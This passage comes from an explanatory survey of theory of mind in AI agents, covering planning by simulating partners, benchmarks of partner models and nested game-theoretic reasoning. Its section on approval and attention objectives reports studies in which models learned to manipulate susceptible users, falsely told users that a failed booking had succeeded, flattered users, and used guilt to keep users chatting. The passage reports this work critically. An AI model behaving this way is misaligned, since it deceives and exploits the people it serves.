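Zhou and colleagues also ran 100 simulations each of cooperative and competitive scenes, with o1 as the agent and o3 as the predictor. In a cooperative scene, two people try to find out which friends they have in common, while in a competitive one, a buyer and a seller haggle over a television. Looking ahead helped in both, but more in the competitive scenes, where the agent could adjust an offer to the reply it expected. This fits the kitchen example, since predictions help most when the best action depends on something hidden. But the baseline agents didn't revise their drafts, so some of the gain may come from revision itself or from a stronger model's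 advice.

#### Training on the conversations that went well

*Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents* (Hwang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes ToMA, an agent trained on simulations of how conversations might continue. Each simulation begins with the first few turns of an existing conversation. In one scene, two friends are camping in the cold with a single blanket, which one wants to keep and the other wants to share. The model writes two hypotheses about the speakers' mental states, such as that the friend is cold and uncomfortable, and two possible remarks for each hypothesis. The program continues the conversation from each of the four remarks for up to four more turns, with another language model as the partner. A third model then scores how far each speaker achieved their goal, and the program averages the two scores.

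The program keeps every pair of hypothesis and remark with an average score of at least 9 out of 10, or the highest-scoring pair if none reaches 9. Suppose a selfish remark would score 9 for the speaker and 3 for the friend, while an offer to take turns would score 7 and 8. The program would keep the offer, because its average is 7.5 and the selfish remark's is 6. Finally, Hwang and colleagues train the model to produce the hypotheses and remarks that the program kept. When ToMA later takes part in a conversation, it writes hypotheses about the speakers' mental states and then a remark, without simulating any replies, so in Ho and colleagues' terms, training has turned much of the planning into habit.

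The table gives the average goal score on SOTOPIA's hard scenes, with the same model playing both characters.

| Version | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaks directly | 4.96 | 5.26 | 4.22 |
| Writes down mental states first, no training | 5.27 | 5.86 | 4.80 |
| Trained on remarks only | 5.23 | 5.70 | 4.85 |
| Trained on mental states only | 5.42 | 6.30 | 5.06 |
| ToMA, trained on both | 5.88 | 6.32 | 5.68 |

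Simply asking the model to write down mental states before speaking gave between a third and a little over half of ToMA's gain. ToMA also scored higher on preserving the characters' relationship. For the smallest model, this score rose from 0.18 to 1.90 on a scale from −5 to 5. ToMA's advantage grew in longer conversations, where the untrained model tended to repeat the same argument.

The results were less clear when ToMA talked to an ordinary model instead of a copy of itself. The 3B version scored lower on its own goal than its untrained counterpart when the partner was a 7B model (3.95 against 4.35) or a 32B model (3.48 against 3.63). Hwang and colleagues suggest that a small model struggles against a larger, less considerate partner. The training objective may also have contributed, because an agent that learned to maximise the average of both scores will sometimes concede to a partner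 that doesn't reciprocate. The 7B version did as well as its untrained counterpart or better with every partner.

ToMA's hypotheses don't have to be true. The program kept whichever ones led to good simulated conversations, and Hwang and colleagues say they were aiming for useful mental states rather than a single correct account of them. The program would keep a false guess that happened to prompt a polite offer. *Mind or Message?* (2026), the audit of negotiating agents mentioned earlier, found that the agents' models of their partners were much weaker than their conversations suggested. So a high score on SOTOPIA is poor evidence that an agent understands its partner.

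#### Simulating every option

Fei and Zhao's program, MENTIS, comes closer to the full loop, although it is given the possible actions instead of generating them. It reads a scene and describes the physical situation and everyone's mental states. Then it works out what the person choosing an action can see and know, and simulates the result of each of the six actions. A language model scores each result for whether the person would choose that action given her beliefs and goals, whether it is physically possible, and whether it is socially appropriate. A safety check can rule out an action. Fixed rules outside the language model then pick the action with the highest score.

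The test was to choose a person's most likely next action in each of 448 scenes, presented as text, pictures or video. Averaged over eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, the scores (F1, a measure of accuracy) were 63.3 for answering directly, 74.6 for reasoning step by step, and 77.9 for taking a majority vote over six attempts. Writing down the situation and mental states in a fixed format raised the score to 82.6, and simulating each option raised it to 87.9. People scored 98.5. When Fei and Zhao removed the mental states from MENTIS, its score fell by 12.1 points. The improvement over direct answers was largest in scenes about relations between people, where GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 66.5 to 92.9.

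The extra simulation clearly helps, and six votes are a fair check that the gain doesn't come only from more computation. But the task is prediction, with no live partner to respond to the choice. The scoring also mixes what a person would do with what she should do. A veto on unsafe actions hurts prediction, because people do unsafe things, but it makes more sense for planning.

### Why longer simulations go wrong

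If each simulated turn has a 0.9 chance of being roughly right, and a mistake ruins everything after it, a four-turn simulation will be roughly right throughout 66% of the time and an eight-turn simulation only 43%. A mistake can do less damage in a real conversation, since people repair misunderstandings, but the simulated partner may not repair them the way the real one would.

*Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a predictor, which gives the next state, from a simulator, which chains predictions into sequences that a planner can compare. A model that predicts the next state well may still simulate sequences poorly. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026), which uses a language model to predict the results of an agent's everyday actions, lists as a limitation that errors build up over long sequences. The language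 model also doesn't learn from the interaction, so it can repeat the same mistake.

MENTIS shows how errors spread even within a single step. In tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, Fei and Zhao replaced the model's intermediate results with correct ones written by annotators, one stage at a time. The score rose from 90.7 to 94.2 with the correct consequences of each action, to 93.5 with the correct starting situation, and to 92.4 with the correct account of what the person could see and know. The gains from correcting each of the four stages separately add up to 8.7 points, but correcting all four together gained only 6.3. The stages share errors, because a program that gets the starting situation wrong will usually get the consequences wrong too. Predicting how the situation changes was the largest source of error, and a longer simulation repeats this stage.

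Looking further ahead did not clearly improve ToMA's results. The 3B version's average across the goal, relationship and knowledge scores was 4.01 when its training simulations ran for four turns, 4.24 with six, and 4.06 with eight. Considering more candidate remarks didn't steadily improve the average either. It was 4.01 with two remarks per hypothesis, 3.81 with three, and 4.18 with four. Each average comes from a single run on 70 conversations, so the differences may be noise.

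Considering more candidates also makes the planner more likely to choose an action because the simulation overrated it. Suppose ten remarks are all really worth 5, and the simulation's scores are off by random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring remark will then score about 6.5 on average. Zhou and colleagues raise a related worry that in longer simulations, an agent may adapt to quirks of the simulated conversation that the real one won't share.

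The usual remedy is to simulate a few turns, take only the first action, and plan again after the real reply. If Maya says "I know, I read the chat", the observer can discard the predictions that assumed she didn't know. Replanning doesn't help when the first action, such as an accusation or a confession, can't be taken back. The planner should then look further ahead and trust the result less.

### The choice of objective

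The loop works for any goal. Suppose there is only enough tea for one cup, and the observer wants it. The predictions in the first table stay the same, but saying nothing is now the best action because it makes Maya most likely to open the wrong cupboard. Chen and colleagues mention that the same kind of planning can be used to cheer people up, make them feel guilty as a punishment, or write a tragic character to make an audience cry. A more accurate partner model makes the planner better at achieving any of these goals.

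Even a well-meaning planner can have the wrong objective. Fei and Zhao discuss a pupil who may have given a wrong answer because she is missing a concept, lacks confidence or wasn't paying attention. A corrected solution helps in the first case but may discourage her in the second. A tutor who plans only for the next right answer could give the corrected solution in every case, but planning for what the pupil will be able to do next week requires finding out what went wrong. When the planner is unsure about someone's consent or distress, Fei and Zhao recommend asking, offering options or leaving the decision to a person.

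Grace's T-shirt lie is harder to classify. Harold gets the lunch he wanted, and falsely believing in free T-shirts does him little harm. But Grace has decided for him what he may know, and her plan works only as long as he doesn't see what she is doing. Ho and colleagues note that how Harold judges the lie will depend on whether he thinks she meant to help him or to prank him.

A social planner can distinguish help from manipulation by predicting how the other person would react on learning the whole plan. Maya wouldn't mind learning that the observer told her about the tea to spare her a disappointment. A friend can know that you are trying to cheer her up and still feel better. Most people are glad to have been fooled about a surprise party. But someone who learns that a colleague cried in order to get an extension will feel used. The planner already has a partner model, so this test takes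 only one more simulation, in which the other person finds out. Its weakness is that the planner relies on its own prediction, so it will approve a lie if it wrongly predicts forgiveness.

Scoring actions for social appropriateness does not ensure honesty. In the example that Fei and Zhao use to illustrate MENTIS, Alice wants to covertly delay Bob from finding a folder. The winning option, in which she puts on a pretence and sends him to look elsewhere, scores 0.9 for social appropriateness. So a designer who wants an honest planner has to make honesty a separate requirement.

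#### When the score is approval or attention

Approval and attention are easy to measure, so they are tempting objectives. Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to win positive feedback from simulated users, and some models learned to manipulate those users. A model acting as a therapist encouraged harmful behaviour that users were already inclined toward, and a booking assistant told users that a failed booking had succeeded. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise and target them while behaving well with the rest. Filtering the training data with another language model helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others.

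No one had given these models an explicit planning loop. Training found effective behavior by strengthening whatever earned approval, so an agent can become manipulative without ever simulating its target. The users were simulated, and the researchers had built in the weaknesses that the models found. But a milder case occurred in a real product. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter its users, and said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

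Real people do reward flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) had people talk to language models about personal conflicts. Those who talked to a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again. If a planner had used these ratings to measure how helpful it was, flattery would have raised its score.

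*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) studied how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. Across 1,200 farewells on six popular apps, the chatbot sent an emotionally manipulative message more than a third of the time, such as one that made the user feel guilty about leaving or hinted at something they would miss. In experiments with 3,300 adults, such messages increased people's activity in the app after saying goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger explained the effect, not enjoyment. The messages also made people more likely to say they would stop using the app. The study doesn't show whether the companies intended the manipulation or the chatbots picked it up from their training. An angry reply would count as a success for a planner scored on minutes of use.

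Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Because the effect is enough, a company can't avoid the ban by saying that its chatbot learned the technique in training. A separate ban covers exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or their social or economic situation, again where significant harm is likely.

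The ban requires significant harm, so it leaves out a good deal. A goodbye that uses guilt to keep an adult chatting for ten more minutes probably isn't covered, but the same message sent every night to a lonely teenager might be. The Act also forbids systems that infer people's emotions from their faces, voices or other biometric data in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. This restricts the partner model itself there, regardless of how the planner would use it.

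## Testing whether the model of the other person is right

Suppose an assistant in Maya's kitchen tells her that the tea is now on the right, and she thanks it. It may have worked out that she missed the swap, or it may tell everyone who comes in where the tea is. One conversation can't show which. An assistant that tells everyone will score 100% if Maya has missed the swap in every test, but only 50% if she already knows about it in half of the tests and silence is the right choice in those.

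Correct answers about stories have a similar weakness. A system can pass the false-belief task without any notion of belief, as Grace's record of past lunches could, and its training data probably includes many versions of Sally's story. In 2023, the psychologist Tomer Ullman found that trivial changes to such stories made the language models of the time fail. Even an agent that correctly works out what Sally believes may not use that information when it decides what to do.

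### Using the answer to a question

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models use what they can infer about a character. It contains 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary takes it off the supermarket shelf and heads for the cashier. The model has to say whether Mary is likely to know about the mould and whether she will pay for the can or report the mould. It is then told that she paid, and has to say whether that was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing scores 50%.

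| Model | Does she know? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview (2024) | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

The 2025 models come from a later version of the paper, and GPT-5 is the newest it covers. These models nearly always answered correctly about what Mary knew, but they often predicted her behaviour as if she knew about the mould. Scores far below 50% in the last column show that they consistently blamed Mary for buying mouldy chips, projecting the reader's knowledge onto her rather than guessing. The wording may explain some of this, since "reasonable" could refer to how the purchase turned out, but people answered the three questions more consistently.

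Reminding Claude 3.5 Sonnet of its own first answer raised its score from 67.0% to 96.9% on behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgment. So it could use the information but often failed to do so unprompted. GPT-4o improved too, but reached only 42.2% on judgment. Telling the models to think step by step generally helped less. In one story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned at length about how dangerous the snake was and concluded that the neighbour would call animal control, overlooking the fact that he couldn't see the snake.

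*DialToM* (2026) lists another recent benchmark, RecToM, that found a gap between inferring mental states and predicting behaviour.

### Responding to a partner

Predicting what Mary will do is still only answering a question. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own actions to them. They measure the second by regret, the reward an agent loses by not making the best possible response to this particular partner:

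regret = Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ)

Here r*ₜ is the reward that the best response would earn in round t, and rₜ is what the agent earned.

In the simplest experiment, a language model plays 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a partner that makes the same move every time. A win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. After a few rounds, the language model should win nearly every time. If it instead plays the three moves equally often, it will average 0 per round, which is 1 less than the best possible score (a regret of 1).

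Llama 2 70B, an open model from 2023, predicted its partner's next move correctly 96.8% of the time, yet its regret was 0.97 per round. If it had acted on its predictions, its regret would have been 0.05. A simple learning program that kept a table of past results had a regret of 0.08. The newer Llama 3 70B did better, but its regret was 0.24 even when Riemer and colleagues told it the partner's next move.

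A small reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1 had the opposite problem, with a regret of only 0.07 even though it predicted just 63.7% of its partner's moves. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a tit-for-tat partner, the same model predicted 88.9% of moves but had a regret of 4.8 points per round, compared with 0.25 for the simple program. Prediction and regret therefore both need to be measured. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the mismatch between them the "knowing-doing gap".

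### Finding out what the partner knows and wants

A few moves of rock-paper-scissors reveal everything about the constant partner, but most partners are harder to learn about, and an agent may have to ask them questions. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a game called MindGames. A persuader messages a target to try to get it to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, so there are nine facts to know. The persuader knows all nine, but the target is missing four of them and has its own likes and dislikes. The persuader may withhold facts but can't lie.

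The target is a scripted program. It chooses the proposal that best fits its preferences given what it knows, and it answers questions truthfully but volunteers nothing. In one game, the target is set to dislike fast AI development and like public trust. It favours proposal C at first, and the persuader has to move it to proposal A. To win, the persuader has to reveal that A slows development and C speeds it up, while withholding other facts. For example, if the persuader adds that B also slows development and raises public trust, the target will choose B.

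The persuader could see what the target knew and wanted in half of the games, and had to find out in the other half. Revealing facts at random wins about 7.5% of the time at best. When the persuader could see this information, OpenAI's o1-preview won 78% of games and people won 22%. When the persuader had to find out, people won 29% and o1-preview won 18%, and o1-preview's result was not significantly better than chance.

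The main reason was that the models asked too few questions. They asked about everything the target knew and wanted in at most 23% of games, compared with about 40% for people. In its first message, o1-preview revealed 2.3 facts on average, while people revealed 0.5. A hint to consider asking questions helped little. But when Moore and colleagues required each turn to be either a question or a disclosure, o1-preview won 80% of games, though this test had only 20. So it could use the answers to plan once the format prompted it to ask.

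People's 29% is also unimpressive. Some participants won every game and others won none, and being shown the target's mind didn't help them. Moore and colleagues suspect that many had trouble with the instructions. The clearest difference between people and the model is therefore how much each depended on being shown the target's mind.

#### Persuading without a partner model

In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with o3, OpenAI's reasoning model from April 2025, and added human targets. Some of these targets chose according to values the researchers assigned them, and others according to their own values.

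| Target | People, mind hidden | o3, mind hidden | People, mind shown | o3, mind shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted program | 29% | 6% | 22% | 65% |
| Person with assigned values | 34% | 51% | 35% | 66% |
| Person with their own values | 37% | 43% | 54% | 94% |

o3 failed against the program whenever it had to discover what the target knew and wanted. With real people, it did at least as well as human persuaders, even though it asked few questions. When it wasn't told what people with assigned values knew and wanted, it asked them about this only 0.4 times per game. People often volunteered what they wanted. They may also have gone along with the persuader when the persuader's option was as good for them as their own first choice, whereas the program kept its first choice in a tie.

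Success at persuasion is therefore poor evidence that the persuader has a model of the other person. The exact percentages for human targets are less certain because the researchers excluded more than half of those games. They did so mostly when the target's first choice didn't fit the target's own values. The 94% comes from only 18 games.

### Newer models and harder tasks

Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, found much better results on a task where models change others' beliefs by taking actions. For example, the model might have to make Liam believe that Ava is in the break room when she isn't, which it can do by bringing them both into the room, sending Liam out, and then moving Ava. GPT-5 completed about 80% of the 600 tasks, more than the people tested, although its success varied more between settings.

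Slater and colleagues also turned each task into a set of questions. On the 440 tasks that involved false beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the usual gap, passing 81% when asked questions but only 48% when it had to act. GPT-5 passed 77% as questions and 80% as actions. It completed 82% of the tasks whose questions it had answered correctly and 73% of those where it had got at least one wrong, so its answers did very little to predict which tasks it could carry out.

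This is consistent with the MindGames results. Slater and colleagues' characters always go where the model sends them, and the model doesn't have to find out anything about them. In that respect, the task resembles the games where o3 was given the target's mental states.

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, on tasks in which two or more agents share a simulated house. Each agent knows private facts, can't enter some rooms, and can send only a few messages. On the harder half of the tasks, none of the seven models completed any task in all three attempts, although on average they answered 45.0% of questions about their partners' knowledge correctly.

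The zero is partly due to how the tasks were designed. A program wrote them using examples that current models had mostly failed, and the harder half used more of these failures. On the easier half, Gemini Flash completed 42.5% of attempts but answered only 27.5% of the questions correctly. GPT-5.4 scored 17.5% on both measures.

How the agents failed is more informative than their scores. Juneja and colleagues kept only tasks that the agents could complete when each of them knew all the private facts, so the remaining difficulty came from differences in what each agent knew. They examined 40 failures and traced 37 to poor coordination of knowledge. In one, an agent knew which cabinet the group had to use but told its partners only after they had put the object on the wrong one.

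### An audit with the answers fixed in advance

To test whether a partner model is right, a researcher needs to know the truth about the partner. *Mind or Message?*, the September 2026 audit of negotiating agents, establishes this by making up both sides' preferences before they talk, a procedure simple enough to copy.

Each negotiation covers five issues, such as the terms of a job offer, and each issue has five settings. The two sides get separate tables showing how many points each setting is worth to them, with a maximum of 100. They want opposite things equally strongly on one issue. Two issues matter more to one side than to the other, so they can gain by trading. Both sides want the same thing on the fourth issue and only have to notice that they agree. The fifth matters little to either side.

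A smaller invented example shows how the scoring works. A candidate and an employer have these preferences:

| Issue | Candidate | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | 30 points for high | 30 points for low |
| Remote work | 40 points for remote | 10 points for office |
| Start date | 10 points for late | 40 points for early |
| City | 20 points for London | 20 points for London |

If they meet halfway on everything, each gets 50 points, for a joint value of 100. If they split the difference on salary but agree on remote work, an early start and London, each gets 75, for a joint value of 150. The halfway deal sounds fair but loses a third of the available value. The second deal is Pareto optimal, meaning no other deal would make one side better off without making the other worse off.

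Each of the five issues has five settings, so there are 5⁵ = 3,125 possible deals, and the audit scores every one. Agents based on two families of language model then negotiated 40 scenarios. For each scenario, they negotiated in both role assignments, once with instructions requiring honesty about priorities and once with instructions allowing bluffing, for a total of 40 × 2 × 2 = 160 negotiations.

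The agents reached a deal in 96.2% of the negotiations, after about six turns on average. But only one of the 154 deals was Pareto optimal, and the average deal lost 20.5% of the available joint value. In 76.6% of deals, the agents failed to get the best result on the issue where they wanted the same thing. Allowing the agents to bluff made little difference.

The audit compares these results with a random choice among the deals that both sides would accept. A random deal loses 24.1% of the joint value, slightly more than the agents lost. On the issue where both sides agreed, the agents did no better than chance.

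#### Changing one thing at a time

Poor deals could come from poor bargaining rather than a poor model of the partner. The second part of the audit therefore keeps the transcripts fixed and has a language model read them and report what the partner wants. Before any changes, a reader in the negotiator's position picked the partner's top priority 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among five issues. It was almost equally confident whether it was right or wrong.

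The audit then changes one detail while keeping the evidence about the partner the same. To test for projection, it gives the transcript to an outside reader with its own stake and changes only that reader's payoffs.

| What differs between the two versions | Accuracy in the first | Accuracy in the second |
|---|---|---|
| Reader's payoffs match the partner's, or are inverted | 66.6% | 51.6% |
| Partner's wording is assertive, or accommodating | 52.5% | 47.2% |
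| A label describes the partner as senior, or junior | 52.8% | 52.8% |

The reader's own payoffs changed accuracy by 15.0 points, about three times as much as the partner's tone, even though they contain no information about the partner. An outside reader whose payoffs had not been swapped scored 53.8%, so most of the shift came from the version where the reader happened to share the partner's preferences and could get the right answer by projecting their own. A test in which everyone wants similar things will therefore make an agent's partner model look better than it is.

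The transcripts contained a lot of evidence, so the reader had little need to fall back on its own preferences. If it was still falling back on them, it should have been noticeably less confident.

In the audit, each reader also had to say what the partner believed the reader's own top priority was. Readers' answers matched the partner's reported belief 72.5% of the time, although those beliefs were correct only 51.2% of the time. The paper concludes that agents follow the shared conversation better than the private preferences behind it. Both sides can draw the same mistaken conclusion from the same transcript.

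That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison is weaker evidence for it than it appears, because a single language model answered all 2,880 questions, including those put to the "partner". The 72.5% therefore partly measures how often one model agrees with itself about the same text. A second reader from a different model family would help to show how much of the agreement comes from evidence in the text and how much from the model's own habits. The projection result is less vulnerable to this problem because it compares the reader's answers with the true preferences, though a different reader might project more or less.

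The audit also found only a weak link between understanding the partner and making good deals. The half of negotiations with the more accurate partner models lost 20.0% of the joint value, and the other half lost 21.3%. The more accurate half got the best result on the shared issue in 26.7% of deals, compared with 18.8% for the other half. The researchers measured accuracy after the negotiations instead of varying it, so these small differences don't show that better partner models cause better deals. An agent may also report priorities that it never used when it chose its offers.

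### How closely simulated people match real ones

Testing with real people is slow and expensive, so developers often use simulated people, but MindGames shows that these can be misleading. When human targets had assigned values, Moore and colleagues could calculate what the scripted program would have chosen after the same messages. People made the same choice in 61% of games. In another 20%, they made a different choice that was equally good for them given the information they had, and in the remaining 19% they did better than the program would have.

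The effect on the persuaders' scores was much larger. When the target's mind was hidden, human persuaders persuaded 34% of people with messages that would have persuaded the program 2% of the time. For o3, the figures were 51% and 2%. A developer who tested o3 only against the program would have correctly found that it didn't ask enough questions, but would have badly underestimated its influence on people.

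A "digital twin" is meant to match a particular person more closely. It is usually a language model that is given a detailed record of someone, such as their earlier survey answers, and asked to answer new questions as that person would. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared twins with the people they represented. The paper's accuracy score is one minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

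| Source of the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Detailed record of the person | 0.748 |
| Demographic information only | 0.746 |
| Random answers | 0.629 |

The scoring method makes an accuracy of 0.748 easy to reach. If people's answers were spread evenly from 0 to 1, a program that always answered 0.5 would score 0.75. Giving the model the detailed record barely improved its predictions over demographics alone, and the difference was not statistically significant.

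The study also measured whether twins got the differences between people right, for instance by giving a higher answer for someone who answered higher than others. The detailed record did help on this measure, but the average correlation was only 0.197, which accounts for about 4% of the variation between people. The twins' answers also varied too little, the same fault that CAREBench found in models' predictions of feelings.

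A twin of Maya might therefore give a fair idea of what people like her would say while missing most of what distinguishes her from them. That could be enough to choose a greeting, but not to predict whether she would mind being told about the tea. People also answer the same question differently on different days, so even a perfect twin would not match them every time. A good test would compare the twin's errors with how much the person's answers vary.

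*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) scores the twins' accuracy on a personality questionnaire and also tests whether each item relates to its trait in the same way for twins as for people. A twin could match someone's overall extraversion score while giving a combination of answers that real extraverts rarely give.

### A test list

Someone judging the assistant in Maya's kitchen could do the following:

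1. Decide what Maya wants and knows before the test, and don't tell the assistant. Otherwise there is nothing to score its partner model against.
2. Change only what Maya knows. The assistant should tell her about the tea more often when she missed the swap than when she watched it.
3. Change only what the assistant wants, for example by telling it to save the coffee for someone else. Its estimate of what Maya wants should stay the same. Include people whose tastes differ from its own goals, and score them separately.
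4. Withhold a fact that the assistant needs and could get by asking. Check whether it asks, and whether the answer changes what it does.
5. Record its prediction before each of Maya's replies, and compare its errors with those of a simple rule, such as that she will do what she did yesterday. Look at the direction of the errors too. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2's forecasts of its opponents were off by 97 points on average, on a ladder where strategic nuclear war is 1,000, and it systematically underestimated their aggression.
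6. Run each test several times and measure whether Maya gets her tea. Her thanks don't count, because she may thank the assistant before she opens the cupboard.
7. Repeat some of the tests with real people, and ask them afterwards what they wanted and knew.

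## How many levels deep to model another's reasoning

So far, Maya has chosen a cupboard without wondering what anyone expects her to do, but many decisions depend on such expectations. A driver at a narrow bridge waits or goes depending on what the oncoming driver seems likely to do, and the oncoming driver is making the same guess about her. To plan for someone who is also predicting its actions, an agent needs a partner model that contains a model of the agent itself.

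Depth of reasoning is the number of models nested in this way. A depth-0 player ignores the other players. A depth-1 player predicts what the others will choose, and a depth-2 player predicts what they will choose given what they expect her to choose.

### Guessing two thirds of the average

In a game economists call the beauty contest, everyone in a group secretly picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. The name comes from John Maynard Keynes, who compared the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers try to pick the faces that other readers will find prettiest.

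Depth-0 players might pick anything, so their guesses average 50. A depth-1 player expects that average and guesses 33.3. A depth-2 player expects everyone else to guess 33.3, so she guesses 22.2. Each further level multiplies the guess by two thirds:

guess at depth k = 50 × (2/3)ᵏ

The guesses shrink towards 0, which is the game's equilibrium because if everyone guesses 0, nobody gains by changing their guess alone. Real groups usually guess higher. *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) collected results from many kinds of people, and the group average was typically between 20 and 35. The last column of this table shows which depth would have come closest to the winning number in five of the groups.

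| Group | Average guess | Two thirds of it | Closest depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech board | 42.6 | 28.4 | 1 |
| Chief executives | 37.9 | 25.3 | 2 |
| US high-school students | 32.5 | 21.7 | 2 |
| Portfolio managers | 24.3 | 16.2 | 3 |
| Game theorists | 19.1 | 12.7 | 3 |

Among the chief executives, a depth-5 player would have guessed 6.6 and missed by about 19, while a depth-1 player would have missed by 8. A guess of 0 would have missed by slightly more than a guess of 50.

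With only two players, the lower number always wins, so 0 is the best guess however deeply the other person reasons. Few people notice this. Pairs of Caltech students guessed 21.7 on average, and pairs from a nearby community college guessed 54.2.

### The cognitive hierarchy

The formula above assumes that everyone else reasons exactly one level less deeply than the player. Camerer and colleagues' cognitive hierarchy model replaces this with a mixture. The share of people at depth k follows a Poisson distribution:

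f(k) = e^(−τ) × τᵏ / k!

Here τ is the average depth. A depth-k player knows the relative proportions of all the shallower players but assumes that no one else reasons as deeply as she does. She therefore believes that the share of players at depth h is f(h) divided by the sum of f over depths 0 to k − 1, and she chooses the best response to that mixture.

With τ = 1.5 and a large group, the model gives these guesses:

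| Depth | Share of people | Guess if everyone else is one level lower | Guess in the cognitive hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 5% | 9.9 | 22.8 |

The average guess in this population is 33.5, so the winning number is 22.3. In the right-hand column, deeper players' guesses get steadily closer to 22.3 because they account for the many people who still guess 50 or 33.3. A deep reasoner therefore loses when she assumes that the others have thought nearly as far as she has, not simply because she thinks through many levels.

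In 24 data sets from beauty contests, the estimates of τ had a median of 1.30 and a mean of 1.61. In 60 other games, the median was 1.55. Camerer and colleagues suggest 1.5 as a default for a new game, but the right value varies a good deal. It was 3.7 for game theorists and 3.0 for readers who entered a newspaper contest, and it roughly doubled when the experimenters raised the stakes from $1 to $4 per round. The model fails in a few games where many people choose the equilibrium strategy although no number of reasoning steps leads to it.

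It is more useful for a planner to know how much they could earn by acting on these predictions. Camerer and colleagues compared what participants earned with what someone would have earned by knowing exactly how often the others chose each option. A player who chose the best response to the cognitive hierarchy's predictions would have closed between 17% and 71% of that gap, depending on the set of games. A player who expected everyone to play the equilibrium would have closed at most 39% of it, and in one set would have earned less than the participants did.

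### Planning with a model inside a model

Guessing games last one round, and the only thing hidden from each player is what the others choose. When an agent acts repeatedly and sees only part of what is happening, engineers often model its task as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The agent assigns a probability to each possible state of the world, updates the probabilities after every observation, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward over time.

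In a standard example, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. The agent gains 10 points for finding the prize and loses 100 for meeting the tiger. It can also give up 1 point to listen for a growl, which comes from the tiger's side 85% of the time. On the last turn, it should open a door only if it is more than 90% sure where the tiger is. One growl from the left makes it 85% sure the tiger is there, and a second growl from the left makes it 97% sure.

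Now suppose that another agent is also listening and opening doors, and that the tiger moves to a random side whenever anyone opens one. If the other agent opened a door between the two growls, the earlier growl no longer indicates where the tiger is, and our agent is only 85% sure. Our agent therefore has to estimate when the other is likely to open a door, which depends on what the other has heard.

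Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, handle this with an interactive POMDP, which adds a model of the other agent to the hidden state. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) gives the definition compactly:

ISᵢ,ₗ = S × Mⱼ,ₗ₋₁, with ISᵢ,₀ = S

S is the set of states of the physical world, and Mⱼ,ₗ₋₁ is the set of possible models of agent j, nested to level l − 1. At level 0, agent i treats j as random noise in the environment. At level 1, i models j, and at level 2, i's model of j includes j's model of i.

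After each turn, agent i updates the probability of every combination of world state and model of j. It predicts j's action from the model, predicts how both agents' actions change the world, and checks the result against what it observed. It also works out what j probably observed and revises the beliefs it attributes to j to match. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that no agent can directly read or change another's mind. Grace, likewise, can change Harold's beliefs only through what he sees and hears.

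These calculations take a lot of computing power. As *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning* (2023) points out, inferring what j has in mind and planning one's own action depend on each other. If the agent considers M models at each level, solving the problem at level l takes on the order of Mˡ ordinary POMDPs. With ten models, that is 10 at level 1, 100 at level 2 and 1,000 at level 3, and even a single POMDP can be very hard to solve. Researchers therefore approximate the answer with random samples or trained neural networks. However many levels the agent models, it may still fail to predict an opponent who reasons more deeply.

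### What each extra level gains

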